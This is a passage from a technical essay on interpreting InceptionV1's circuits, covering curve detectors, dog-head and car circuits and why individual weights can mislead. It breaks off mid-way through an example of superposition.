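The curve detectors that the project studied most closely are ten neurons in the fifth layer of InceptionV1, which the project calls mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each has its own preferred orientation. According to the project, the network builds them up as follows:

1. First-layer Gabor filters detect edges at particular angles.
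2. Neurons in the next two layers combine these into rudimentary lines and very small curves.
3. Fourth-layer neurons combine the rudimentary lines into better line detectors and early curve detectors.
4. Fifth-layer neurons combine those lines and early curves into full curve detectors.

Olah and colleagues use the last step to explain the method. When an early curve detector has the same orientation as a full curve detector for an arch, the effective weights between them are strongly positive along an arch-shaped path and slightly negative or zero elsewhere. The full detector therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve where an arch would have them. If the early detector has the opposite orientation, like a cup instead of an arch, the weights along the same path are negative.

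Here are two made-up kernels with this pattern:

```
early arch detector         early cup detector
0   1   1   1   0           0  -1  -1  -1   0
1   0   0   0   1          -1   0   0   0  -1
0   0   0   0   0           0   0   0   0   0
0   0   0   0   0           0   0   0   0   0
0   0   0   0   0           0   0   0   0   0
```

Suppose the full detector has a bias of −3. If the early arch detector has an activation of 1 at each of the five positions on the path, the output is 5 − 3 = 2. If the same five activations lie in a straight row along the top, only three of them fall on positive weights, and the output is 0. If the five activations are on the path but the early cup detector is also active at two of those positions, as it might be in a pattern of fish scales, the output is 5 − 2 − 3 = 0.

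The inhibition may also explain why early curve detectors respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, while the full ones don't. Negative weights from the opposite detectors would remove this response, though other weights could contribute.

The kernels also reflect smaller differences in orientation than this example shows. On an arch, the line slopes downwards on the right, so an early detector tilted slightly clockwise matches the right side better than the left. Olah and colleagues report that early detectors with slightly different orientations often have stronger weights on the side they match better.

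These weights show composition in the sense of arrangement, because the same early activations produce a different output in different places. But the response is graded: the made-up detector still outputs 1 with four of its five pieces in place, and the real ones respond moderately to curves that are too flat or slightly turned. So the earlier definition, that a neuron responds only when its parts are in the right places, is a little too strict even for the best example.

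The parts here also differ from those in the standard account. A short curve is part of a longer one, but it isn't part of an object in the way a wheel is part of a car.

### Why the weights rotate

The pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation from one full curve detector to the next. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata, Voss and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a general pattern in which a network learns many transformed copies of one feature and connects them by symmetric weights. This symmetry makes a circuit much easier to understand, since the explanation for one curve detector applies, after a rotation, to the others.

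It also makes coincidence an unlikely explanation for the arch-shaped kernels. A search through thousands of kernels will turn up some that look meaningful by chance, but chance would probably not produce the same shape at every orientation, and only between the neurons where the account predicts it.

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for such symmetry. It proves that if transforming a network's input always transforms its output in a corresponding way, then some choice of weights gives the same overall function with a matching symmetry in every layer. The proof assumes that the function determines the weights in a suitable sense, which mathematicians have established for many kinds of network but only conjecture for others.

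The theorem only partly explains the curve detectors. It assumes a symmetry of the whole network, but the rotating weights are a property of the early layers. An ImageNet classifier need not give the same scores to an upside-down photograph, and most photographs are the right way up. The theorem fits mirror images better, because a mirrored Samoyed is still a Samoyed, and the dog-head circuit does have a mirror symmetry.

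### Seven arguments that the neurons detect curves

Reading the kernels this way presupposes that the neurons at both ends detect curves. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for this in the case of the full detectors, and suggest using the same seven for other features:

1. *Feature visualization.* Optimizing an image to activate one of the neurons reliably produces curves.
2. *Photographs.* The ImageNet images that activate a neuron strongly contain curves at the expected orientation. Those that activate it moderately tend to contain less perfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle.
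3. *Synthetic images.* The neurons respond to drawn curves near the expected orientation, on various backgrounds, and don't respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. *Joint tuning.* As one rotates a photograph that activates a neuron, its activation fades and the neuron for the next orientation takes over.
5. *How the network builds the feature (circuit-based).* The incoming weights amount to a procedure for detecting curves, and contain no sign of a second cause of activation.
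6. *How the network uses the feature (circuit-based).* The neurons downstream detect things that involve curves, such as circles, spirals and rounded solid shapes, and their weights use the curve detectors in the expected way.
7. *A handwritten circuit (circuit-based).* Weights set by hand according to this understanding produce neurons that behave much like the learned ones.

The first argument relies on feature visualization, which covers only the top of a neuron's range. For the second, one researcher hand-sorted over 800 photographs from the whole range of one neuron's activations into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no relevant curve. The researchers then weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output.

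That is a smaller majority than the name "curve detector" suggests. The researchers attribute some of the remainder to labelling errors, because when they checked what had activated the neuron, they found faint curves in many of the images labelled as unrelated. This is plausible, but someone who expects curves may be too ready to see them.

The drawn curves are stronger evidence, since the experimenter controls everything in them. Some produced activations 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average for photographs. The neurons also proved fragile in these tests, as changes in angle or curvature that a person could barely see sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations.

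Olah and colleagues conclude that curves activate these neurons, that each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation, and that any other cause of activation, if there is one, must be rare or weak.

The division between the first four arguments and the last three matters for the composition claim because the labels at both ends of a link need support that doesn't come from the link itself. It would be circular to call a neuron a curve detector only because it has large weights from early curve detectors. The first four arguments avoid this problem because they depend only on how the neurons respond to images.

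The same safeguard is weaker in later layers. Olah and colleagues write that some of the response-based methods take a lot of effort for abstract features, while the circuit-based ones are still easy to apply. Researchers can easily draw a curve at every angle, but they would struggle to make a comparable set of dog heads. They may therefore be tempted to rely more on the weights in the layers where the labels are least certain.

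### A curve detector written by hand

The seventh argument is the most demanding, because it requires understanding the circuit well enough to choose values for thousands of weights. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that one of the researchers set the weights of a small network by hand, without copying them from InceptionV1. The network goes from edges through lines and early curves to full curves. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, but its rotational symmetry leaves far fewer separate decisions to make.

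The researchers tested the handmade and learned neurons on drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations. The handmade neurons' overall pattern of responses approximated that of the learned ones, though the comparison doesn't give a single accuracy figure. The handmade neurons were less robust to changes in colour and texture.

The handmade network shows that the described procedure is sufficient to detect curves. On its own, this would be weak evidence about InceptionV1, since two networks can respond alike but compute differently. But InceptionV1's learned weights visibly have the pattern the procedure calls for, and the handmade network confirms that this pattern does what the researchers thought it did. Together, the two pieces of evidence are much more convincing than either one alone.

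The remaining gap probably lies in the small weights. Olah and colleagues say that the curve detectors have a long tail of minor connections, and that they don't understand the role of many of them. Together, such weights can matter. If a neuron has ten inputs with a weight of 1 and 240 inputs with a weight of 0.05, and all are equally active, the large weights contribute 10 and the small ones 12. In practice, small positive and negative weights may largely cancel out. But the handmade neurons lack something that lets the real ones ignore colour and texture, and some of the unexplained connections may supply it.

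A stronger test would be to put the handmade neurons into InceptionV1 and see whether it still classifies photographs correctly. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in reverse engineering neural networks, reports that the project did this and mostly recovered the original performance, but gives no figure. Its author warns that image models are outside his expertise. One of the listed problems is how much of the original performance handwritten curve detectors can recover, particularly if they handle colour. The result therefore seems too uncertain to count as strong evidence.

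### Dog heads facing left and right

Many of ImageNet's categories are dog breeds, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for dog-related features. Among them, Olah and colleagues describe a circuit that spans four layers and detects dog heads whichever way they face. For three layers, the circuit has two mirror-image pathways, one for features of heads facing left and the other for features of heads facing right, which inhibit each other at each step. Finally, neurons that take positive input from both pathways respond to a head facing either way. The researchers call this pattern "unioning over cases".

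A made-up version has one number for the evidence of a left-facing head, L, and one for a right-facing head, R:

```
left  = max(0, L − R)
right = max(0, R − L)
head  = left + right
```

| L | R | Head, with mutual inhibition | Head, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With inhibition, the output is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two inputs, so it is active when exactly one of them is. Olah and colleagues say only that the real circuit has some XOR-like properties, so its inhibition is presumably less complete than in the table.

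The last row distinguishes the circuit from one that detects dog features in any arrangement. An eye, a snout and fur in random places would tend to provide some evidence for both directions, and the two pathways would suppress each other. Olah and colleagues found it surprising that training produced two separate cases and a step that merges them, since it could have produced a detector for both directions that depended little on where the eyes, fur and snout were. However, a dog looking straight at the camera may also provide evidence for both directions, so the network must recognise it some other way.

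The steps of the circuit show different grades of composition. Arrangement is clearest in a pair of neurons that detect a head together with a neck. The neuron for dogs facing left has its positive weights from the head detector on the left of the kernel, where the head would be, and the other neuron has them on the right. In the merging step, either pathway is enough to activate the final neuron, so the step is an OR, or dependence without conjunction in the terms used earlier. Position still matters somewhat in this step, because the regions of positive weight extend from the centre in different directions for the two pathways, so that the snout ends up at the same point whichever way the dog is facing.

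The standard account has no obvious place for this last kind of step, because a right-facing head is a form of dog's head, not a part of one. A strong positive weight between two correctly labelled neurons can therefore mean that one feature is a part of the other or a version of it, and someone reading the diagram has to decide which from the meaning of the labels.

There is also less evidence for this circuit than for curves. It consists of feature visualizations, photographs that activate the neurons, and the weights. Olah and colleagues suggest also testing the circuit with dog heads rendered from a 3D model at different angles, much as drawn curves were used to test the curve detectors.

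They also briefly mention that head features influence the later head detectors through more direct pathways that bypass the division into left and right. They don't say how strong these pathways are, and the diagram would look the same whether they were strong or weak. If the direct pathways supply most of the activation, the final neuron might respond to a jumble of dog parts almost as well as to a head. If they supply little, the two-pathway explanation is nearly complete.

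Changing the weights could settle this, and Olah and colleagues said they planned to do so. In the made-up version, removing the mutual inhibition changes only the last row of the table, so the final neuron should respond much as before to ordinary heads but more strongly to images that contain evidence for both directions.

### A car from windows and wheels

The car detector is the example closest to the textbook account. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to cars in mixed4c, a layer somewhat past the middle of InceptionV1. Its incoming weights from a window detector are positive at the top of the kernel, and those from a wheel detector are positive at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect other things, especially dogs.

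The positions of the weights make this look like a plain case of arrangement, but they leave open whether the neuron needs both windows and wheels. Here is a made-up car detector:

```
window kernel     wheel kernel
1   1   1         0   0   0
0   0   0         0   0   0
0   0   0         1   0   1
```

Suppose that a car activates the window detector at all three upper positions and the wheel detector at both lower corners, each with a value of 1. The output then depends on the bias:

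| Image | Sum | Output with bias −1 | Output with bias −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole car | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Windows only | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Wheels only | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Car upside down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With either bias, the neuron stays inactive for the upside-down car, so its response depends on the position of the parts. With a bias of −4, it is active only when windows and wheels appear together. With the other bias, windows near the top or wheels near the bottom are enough, so it would also respond to a row of shop windows or a wheelbarrow.

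Olah and colleagues describe where windows and wheels excite the car neuron, but not what happens when one of them is missing. Their evidence therefore shows that the neuron is sensitive to position, but not that it requires both features. The same gap exists for the dog heads, but it is smaller for the curve detectors, because tests with drawn lines and corners showed how they respond to images with only some features of a curve.

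The result also depends on the upstream neuron being labeled correctly. If InceptionV1's wheel detector also responded to legs and paws, like the AlexNet neuron that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found, the positive weights at the bottom of the kernel would mean something like "whatever the object stands on". The car neuron would still be detecting a part in the right place, but that part would not be specific to cars, so the neuron would need its other inputs to tell cars from cows.

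### Later work on these circuits

Olah and colleagues planned an article on dog heads that would include a test by editing weights, but it is not among the nine articles that Distill lists for the series. Most of those articles concern curves, the early layers or general methods. One describes horizontal bands in the last layer's weights, but not how late neurons combine parts. The series therefore gives its most detailed evidence for features like curves, and its evidence for heads and cars goes no further than the opening essay.

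*200 COP in MI* lists further tests as open problems. One is to apply causal scrubbing to the curve circuit. Causal scrubbing checks whether a proposed explanation accounts for a network's behaviour, and the author expects it to be difficult for images because it requires precisely controlled inputs. Another is to test whether activation patching works on InceptionV1. Activation patching copies activations from the network's run on one image into its run on another to see what changes.

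The ten curve detectors cover orientations unevenly, with gaps where no neuron responds well. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers and tested the resulting directions with the same kind of drawn curves. Some directions closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to curves at orientations in the gaps.

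Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder represented it mainly as two separate curve detectors and one double-curve detector. When Gorton trained autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity, the double-curve detector became weaker and the two single ones became stronger. This suggests that the double-curve detector resulted at least partly from a failure of the method.

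This work strengthens the content claim for curves but shows that the original circuit diagram was incomplete. Tracing only the ten neurons misses the curve features that have no dedicated neuron. The effective weights are also incomplete, because they describe one branch at a time. In the fifth layer, Gorton found no feature that lay entirely within the branch with 5 by 5 kernels, where the curve neurons are concentrated. The most concentrated feature had about 80% of its positive weight in that branch. Curve features were among the most concentrated, so reading a single branch probably loses the least information about them.

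In principle, one can also calculate the weights between such directions by taking the corresponding weighted sums of the weights between neurons. Gorton's study identifies features within each layer but does not trace the links between layers, so it does not test the claim that full curves consist of early curves and lines.

For late layers, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* works in the opposite direction, from a category down. For each of AlexNet's 1,000 category outputs, the method scores the network's connections by how much they contribute to that output and removes the lowest-scoring ones. A median of 5.0% of connections was enough to reach 85% of the full network's result on the researchers' own measure of how well a circuit can stand in for the original.

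This method extends the idea of a circuit to whole categories, and it tests the circuit by removing everything else, which the diagrams of dog heads and cars do not do. But a small percentage of a large network is still a lot to examine. The version of AlexNet described earlier has 256 × 384 = 98,304 kernels between its second and third layers alone, and 5% of them is about 4,900. The method also finds connections that are sufficient for an output without identifying what the neurons along the way detect. For example, the neurons in a "sports car" circuit might detect windows and wheels, or shiny paint and asphalt.

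## Why a weight does not by itself state the link

The curve, dog-head and car circuits all depend on the same inference: the weight from neuron A to neuron B is large and positive, so B is built from A. Even when both neurons have correct labels, this inference needs six further premises:

- The size of the weight measures how strongly A affects B.
- A is active on images where it can make a difference to B.
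- Any neurons between A and B pass the signal on.
- No other route from A to B cancels the effect.
- Nothing else changes A's output before it reaches B.
- B's other inputs add up to little.

All six can fail in a trained classifier. There are ways to correct for each failure, but they bring in assumptions of their own.

### The scale of a weight is partly arbitrary

Suppose A computes max(0, 3x − 1) from an input x, and B reads A with a weight of 0.8. Now multiply A's incoming weight and bias by 10, and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

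```
            A's activation at x = 1      weight to B     contribution to B
original    max(0, 3 − 1)   = 2          0.8             1.6
rescaled    max(0, 30 − 10) = 20         0.08            1.6
```

B still receives the same input for every x, because max(0, αz) = α · max(0, z) for any positive α. The network therefore computes the same function, but the weight now looks negligible. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) groups all the weight settings that differ only by such rescaling into one class, with a free positive factor for every hidden neuron. In a convolutional network, the factor multiplies all of a neuron's incoming kernels and divides all of its outgoing ones.

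Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) show in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* that this can matter in practice. They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, removed the 40% of weights closest to zero, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. When they randomly rescaled the neurons before removing weights, the procedure removed different weights and the final accuracy dropped sharply, even though the rescaling had not changed what the network computed.

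Rescaling multiplies a whole kernel by one positive number, so it can't change the kernel's signs or shape. This objection therefore doesn't apply to the arch shape of the curve detectors' kernels, or to the finding that the car neuron responds to windows above wheels. But rescaling can change comparisons between kernels, such as whether windows or wheels appear to affect the car neuron more, or which inputs are large enough to include in a diagram.

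Training often limits this freedom by penalizing large weights. If A has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, their squares add up to 2. After rescaling by 10, the weights are 10 and 0.1, and their squares add up to 100.01, so a penalty on squared weights favours the balanced version. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) found that the correlation between the size of a neuron's weights and its importance depends on the penalty and the number of neurons. In a fully connected network with no penalty and just enough neurons for its task, about 50, there was almost no correlation. The correlation rose when the network had more neurons than it needed. With a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, the correlation was high regardless of the number of neurons.

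The simplest correction is to multiply the weight by a typical activation of A, which cancels the scaling factor. "Typical" can mean the average or the spread, but the average does not always distinguish a neuron that varies from one that is constant. A neuron with an activation of 10 on 1% of photographs and 0 on the rest has an average of 0.1, the same as a neuron stuck at 0.1 on every photograph. The stuck neuron only adds a constant, which B's bias could supply instead. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) uses the spread, multiplying the variance of a neuron's activation by the sum of its squared outgoing weights, and proves that rescaling does not change the result. For a single link, the equivalent is the weight times A's standard deviation. That standard deviation is about 1 for the rarely active neuron and 0 for the stuck one.

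Any such number depends on the choice of photographs. A neuron for floppy ears will seem more important on ImageNet, with its many dog breeds, than on a collection of street scenes.

### Large weights can have no effect

Suppose B detects dog heads and has a bias of −5, and A detects fish scales and has a weight of 0.8 on B. On a photograph of a fish, A's activation is 2, which adds 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 to B's sum. If B's other inputs are inactive, the sum is 1.6 − 5 = −3.4, so B outputs 0. On a photograph of a dog, A is inactive. Setting the weight to zero therefore can change B's output only if fish scales and dogs appear together. Training would not correct the weight, because its gradient is zero whenever A or B is inactive. The weight could be left over from the random starting values, or a by-product of storing several features in overlapping directions.

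*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes other ways to change the weights of a ReLU network without changing its behaviour:

- *Add a neuron with no outgoing weights.* Its incoming weights can have any values, so they could form a perfect arch-shaped pattern that the network never uses.
- *Duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies.* A weight of 0.8 becomes two weights of 0.4, and either may be too small to appear in a diagram.
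- *Change the first layer's weights along a direction in which the input data never varies.* The sums stay the same on all the data.

The last method also works in later layers if some combination of their activations never varies. Suppose two upstream neurons always have equal activations on real images. Weights of 0.8 and 0 then give B the same input as weights of 5.8 and −5. B cannot be responding to a difference between the two activations, since there is none, but someone reading the second pair of weights might conclude that the first neuron excites B and the second inhibits it.

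These examples were constructed deliberately, so they don't show how common such weights are in trained classifiers. *Circuit Insights* (2025) gives a real example from a language model. Its method relies on the assumption that the strongest weights between features tend to matter across many contexts, and the paper supports this with a case where the same connections appeared both in the weights and in an analysis of one prompt. For one feature in that case, however, the words and word pieces with the strongest weights were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which were unrelated to what the feature did. The next strongest weight was from a feature that did help to explain the first feature's behaviour.

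One way to detect an unused weight is to average A's contribution over only the photographs where B is active. In the fish example, this average is 0. But averaging this way also hides useful inhibition, because a negative weight may matter most when it keeps B inactive, as the weights from early cup detectors do for an arch detector. The average also doesn't help with the weights of 5.8 and −5. If both upstream neurons have an activation of 2, they contribute 11.6 and −10, which both look important. Only their total, 1.6, is meaningful, and finding it requires noticing that the two neurons always vary together.

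### Multiplying through an inactive neuron

The effective weights described in the previous section can be used to read a link through a bottleneck. *Visualizing Weights* extends the idea to neurons several layers apart, under the name "expanded weights". The researchers compute the gradient of the later neuron with respect to the earlier one instead of multiplying the weight arrays by hand. This gradient is how much the later neuron changes per unit change in the earlier one. To compute it, they ignore each nonlinear operation or replace it with the closest linear one.

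Expanded weights, which combine the weights across several layers, can be easier to understand than the weights between each pair of layers. For example, one neuron in the fifth layer of InceptionV1 detects black and white at the centre of its receptive field. Its strongest inputs are several fourth-layer neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. The expanded weights from the third layer show that these inputs together detect an absence of colour in the centre.

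But a ReLU between A and B can make the expanded weight wrong. In this made-up case, A has a weight of 1 on an intermediate neuron C, and C has a weight of 0.8 on B. The expanded weight is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. C also has a bias of −5 and takes input from another neuron, D, with a weight of 4:

| A | D | C = max(0, A + 4D − 5) | Actual input to B | A × expanded weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
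| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The link to B depends on A and D together. Without D, C is off, so A has no effect on B despite the positive expanded weight. A excites B when D is present, but by less than the expanded weight predicts.

With several intermediate neurons, even the sign of the expanded weight can be wrong. If the weights from A to B multiply to +1.2 through one neuron and −0.4 through another, the expanded weight is +0.8. But when the first neuron is off and the second is on, A inhibits B.

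Gonon and colleagues use an exact formula that shows what expanded weights leave out. It applies to ReLU networks with convolutions, pooling and skip connections. For a network with a single output,

```
output(x) = Σ_p  x_p · g_p(x) · (product of the weights along path p)
```

where each path p runs from an input pixel to the output through one neuron per layer. x_p is the value of the pixel where the path starts, and g_p(x) is 1 if every neuron on the path is active for image x and 0 otherwise. Each bias also starts a path, with x_p set to 1. Where there is max pooling, the path must also go through the largest value in the block.

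An expanded weight adds up the same kind of products between A and B, but with every g set to 1. This partly solves the scaling problem. Rescaling an intermediate neuron multiplies one weight on the path and divides the next by the same factor, so their product stays the same, but rescaling A or B still changes the expanded weight.

Gonon and colleagues also propose ranking individual weights by a number that rescaling cannot change. For each weight, they multiply the weights along every path that contains it, then add up the absolute values of these products. In their ResNet-18, pruning by this number worked as well as pruning by weight size, and rescaling did not change the result. However, they compute the number without images, so it also counts paths that no photograph activates.

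Computing the gradient on a particular photograph, with the nonlinearities included, accounts for inactive neurons because it includes only the paths that are active for that photograph. In the table above, the gradient from A to B is 0 in the first row and 0.8 in the last. The gradient accurately gives the effect of changing A only if the same neurons stay on or off, which holds only for small changes. In the last row, reducing A from 3 to 0 turns C off and lowers B's input by 1.6, but the gradient gives a drop of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4.

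### Paths that cancel

A can also affect B by more than one route. Suppose B reads A directly with a weight of 0.6, and also through a neuron C, which has a weight of 1 on A and is read by B with a weight of −0.6. If C has no bias, the two routes cancel for every positive activation of A, so the direct weight is misleading. If C has a bias of −1, they cancel only partly:

| A | Direct input to B | C | Input to B through C | Total |
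|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2 | −1.2 | 0.6 |

B's input therefore depends on whether A is active, but beyond an activation of 1, it no longer depends on how active A is.

Even a few layers can contain millions of paths. With two layers of 100 neurons between A and B, a path can go through any of 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of neurons. If the three steps from A to B use 3 by 3 kernels, each step also has nine possible relative positions. That makes 9³ × 10,000 = 7.29 million paths to B at one position.

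Branches and skip connections create more routes. Most layers of InceptionV1 have four parallel branches, so a path through three such layers can take 4³ = 64 combinations of branches, before counting the neurons within each branch. In a ResNet, a path can go through or skip each block, so three successive blocks give 2³ = 8 routes.

Critics of Veit and colleagues' path counting objected that the output of a nonlinear block doesn't split into separate parts for each path. Gonon and colleagues' formula shows that, for a given image, the output of a ReLU network does split exactly this way. But the paths are not independent. Whether a neuron is active depends on all the paths that reach it, so removing one path can turn others on or off.

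*Visualizing Weights* describes a real case of cancellation in InceptionV1's boundary detectors. Some of their inputs are high-low frequency detectors, which respond when one side of their receptive field has fine texture and the other is smooth. A boundary detector combines detectors for both directions. In simplified form, with T_left and T_right as the amounts of fine texture on each side,

```
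boundary = max(0, T_left − T_right) + max(0, T_right − T_left)
```

The expanded weights from T_left and T_right are both 1 − 1 = 0. Yet the boundary neuron responds whenever the two sides differ, because only one of the two terms is active at a time. The made-up dog-head circuit in the previous section has the same form, so its expanded weights would show no link between evidence for a left-facing head and the final head neuron, although that evidence is enough to activate that neuron.

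*Visualizing Weights* suggests three alternatives. One is the gradient on a particular example, which is +1 or −1 for T_left, depending on which side has more texture. Another is the largest gradient any input can produce, which is +1, but that input might be unlike any photograph. The third is to compute the gradients on many examples and factor them into a few typical cases. Averaging them would not work, because if half the photographs gave +1 and half gave −1, the average would again be 0. Averaging the absolute values would show that there is a link, but not whether it excites or inhibits.

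### Normalization makes neurons depend on their neighbours

In InceptionV1, some activations also change on the way to the next convolution. The network's early layers include local response normalization, which divides each neuron's activation by a number that grows with the activity of nearby neurons at the same position:

```
output_i = a_i / ( k + α · Σ_j a_j² )^β
```

Here a_i is the activation of neuron i, and j runs over neuron i and its neighbours in the layer's numbering. The constants k, α and β are chosen in advance.

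In an example with k = 1, α = 0.03, β = 0.5 and a window of five neurons, A has an activation of 10. If its neighbours are all inactive, A's output is 10 / √(1 + 0.03 × 100) = 5. If one neighbour has an activation of 20 and the rest are inactive, A's output is 10 / √(1 + 0.03 × 500) = 2.5. With a weight of 0.8 from A to B, the active neighbour reduces A's contribution to B from 4 to 2, even if the weight from that neighbour to B is zero.

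Small differences in the formula therefore matter. PyTorch's *LocalResponseNorm*, the version in a widely used machine learning library, divides α by the number of neurons in the window. The version in TensorFlow, another such library, does not, according to the copy of its documentation in w3cschool's *tf.nn.local_response_normalization*. Entering the same constants in both gives different networks:

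| Neighbour's activation | A's output, TensorFlow formula | A's output, PyTorch formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 5 |

Gorton found that an error in this layer had affected a popular PyTorch copy of InceptionV1 from Lucent, a feature visualization library. The conversion from TensorFlow had introduced small differences in the normalization, which significantly changed the network's behaviour. In the GitHub discussion of the correction, liv0617 (2024) writes that the error was hard to test for because the network still worked. The clearest check was to repeat the Circuits project's tests with drawn curves. The corrected version reproduced the original plots, while the faulty version gave very different ones.

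The same kernels can therefore produce different responses if the operations between them differ. Anyone who used the faulty copy to study a circuit from the original project may have been studying a noticeably different network.

Dividing the weight by a typical value of the denominator includes normalization in the link, but assumes that the neighbours' activity stays close to its usual level. Using the gradient on a particular photograph avoids this assumption. It also gives the neighbour a negative link to B, since increasing the neighbour's activity reduces A's contribution, but this counts the neighbour as an input to B even though it may have no weight on B. Normalization also breaks the rescaling symmetry described earlier, because making A's activation ten times larger would reduce its neighbours' outputs.

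### The many small weights

Even if a link passes all these checks, A may account for only a small part of B's activity. A curve detector in the fifth layer of InceptionV1 can take input from any of the 256 neurons in the fourth layer, and a diagram of a dozen links leaves out more than 240 of them. Olah and colleagues acknowledge this long tail of connections. *Visualizing Weights* says "we don't know" how much of the explanation lies in the small weights.

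The sizes of the weights are not enough to determine whether many small inputs together outweigh a few large ones. They did in the previous section's example, but there the small inputs all had the same sign. With the same sign, 250 contributions of 0.1 total 25. If their signs are random and independent, the total is typically only about 0.1 × √250 ≈ 1.6 in magnitude. Which case is the better approximation may vary from image to image, for example if many small inputs become active together in high-contrast photographs.

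For a neuron that reads the layer below directly, the missing part is easy to calculate:

```
remainder(x) = B's sum before the ReLU − bias − contributions of the named inputs
```

Computing this for many photographs shows how much of the variation in B's sum the named inputs explain. If the remainder hardly varies, the diagram is nearly complete for those photographs. If it varies as much as the named contributions, the diagram leaves out much of what determines B's response. The calculation doesn't explain what the remaining inputs do. A bottleneck in between also makes the contributions harder to separate.

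The handmade detectors in *Curve Circuits* worked, which is indirect evidence that the response to drawn curves doesn't depend on most of the small weights, though the response to photographs may.

Another option is to compress all the weights into a few components instead of discarding the small ones. According to *Visualizing Weights*, two components, one for fine texture and one for smooth areas, explain much of the weights of six high-low frequency detectors. But a component can mix several meanings. For a boundary detector, the basic method puts both directions of texture change into the same component, which makes that component hard to interpret. The analysis also becomes less exact because the ReLU acts on individual neurons rather than on components.

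Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tested whether size identifies the important weights. They set weights to zero one at a time in LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, and in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, then ranked the weights by their effect on accuracy. Of the tenth of weights with the greatest effect, at most slightly more than 25% were also in the top tenth by size, compared with about 10% expected by chance. However, removing a single weight from a large network barely changes its accuracy, so they consider the ranking more reliable for LeNet than for the ResNets.

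The largest weights matter as a group. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adding the same small amount to every weight in the top tenth lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 for a random tenth. When Chen and colleagues removed the top tenth from either ResNet and retrained it on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at about chance, but the networks recovered after losing any other tenth. The recovery doesn't show that the smaller weights were unimportant in the original network, because retraining lets the remaining weights take over their role. Removing weights one at a time can't show it either, because many small weights may have no measurable effect individually but a large effect together.

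## Neurons that carry several features at once

The checks on weights so far assume that the neurons at both ends of a link each detect one thing, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several different things. One example is neuron 55 in mixed4e, a later layer of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues argue that these don't share some subtle property, because the neuron's feature visualization contains a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things.

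Suppose, to make up an example, that this neuron has a weight of 0.8 on a later neuron that responds to both lynxes and trucks. The weight could mean six things:

| | Lynx | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| Cat face | Plausible | Implausible |
| Cat legs | Plausible | Implausible |
| Car front | Implausible | Plausible |

The network has only one weight for all six connections. If training raises that weight because car fronts help to recognise trucks, the link from cat faces to trucks grows by the same amount. Olah and colleagues point out that when each neuron has five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider individually. Researchers can partly separate the connections by using photographs to check how much the first neuron contributes when a truck is in view. But they need to know all the meanings of both neurons, and the rarer ones are easy to miss.

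### Cars stored in dog neurons

The car feature has its own neuron in mixed4c, but in the next layer it is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues consider this evidence that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", because the pure car neuron in mixed4c shows that the network had already separated cars from dogs. They argue that mixing the two saves neurons for more important tasks. They call this *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions.

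In a made-up layer, five neurons each respond to a different breed of dog with an activation of 1, and a car activates all five at 0.4. In the next layer, a car detector adds up the five activations with a bias of −1.2, and a detector for the first breed takes input only from the first neuron, with a bias of −0.4.

| Image | Five dog neurons | Car detector | First-breed detector |
|---|---|---|---|
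| Car | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| One dog, first breed | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Two dogs, first and second breeds | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Both detectors work as long as the receptive field contains either a car or a single dog, but the car detector gives the same output for two dogs of different breeds as for a car. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, and Olah and colleagues give the same condition.

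In this example, all of the car detector's inputs come from neurons that anyone would label as dog detectors, so a diagram of the weights would show a car detector built entirely from dog detectors. These neurons do detect dogs, but the labels leave out the other feature they carry, which is the one this link depends on.

### Three features in two neurons

The smallest useful example of superposition has three features and two neurons. It needs activations that can be negative, as they can be before a ReLU. Each feature is a direction, with the three spaced 120 degrees apart:

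```
wheel = ( 1.00,  0.00)
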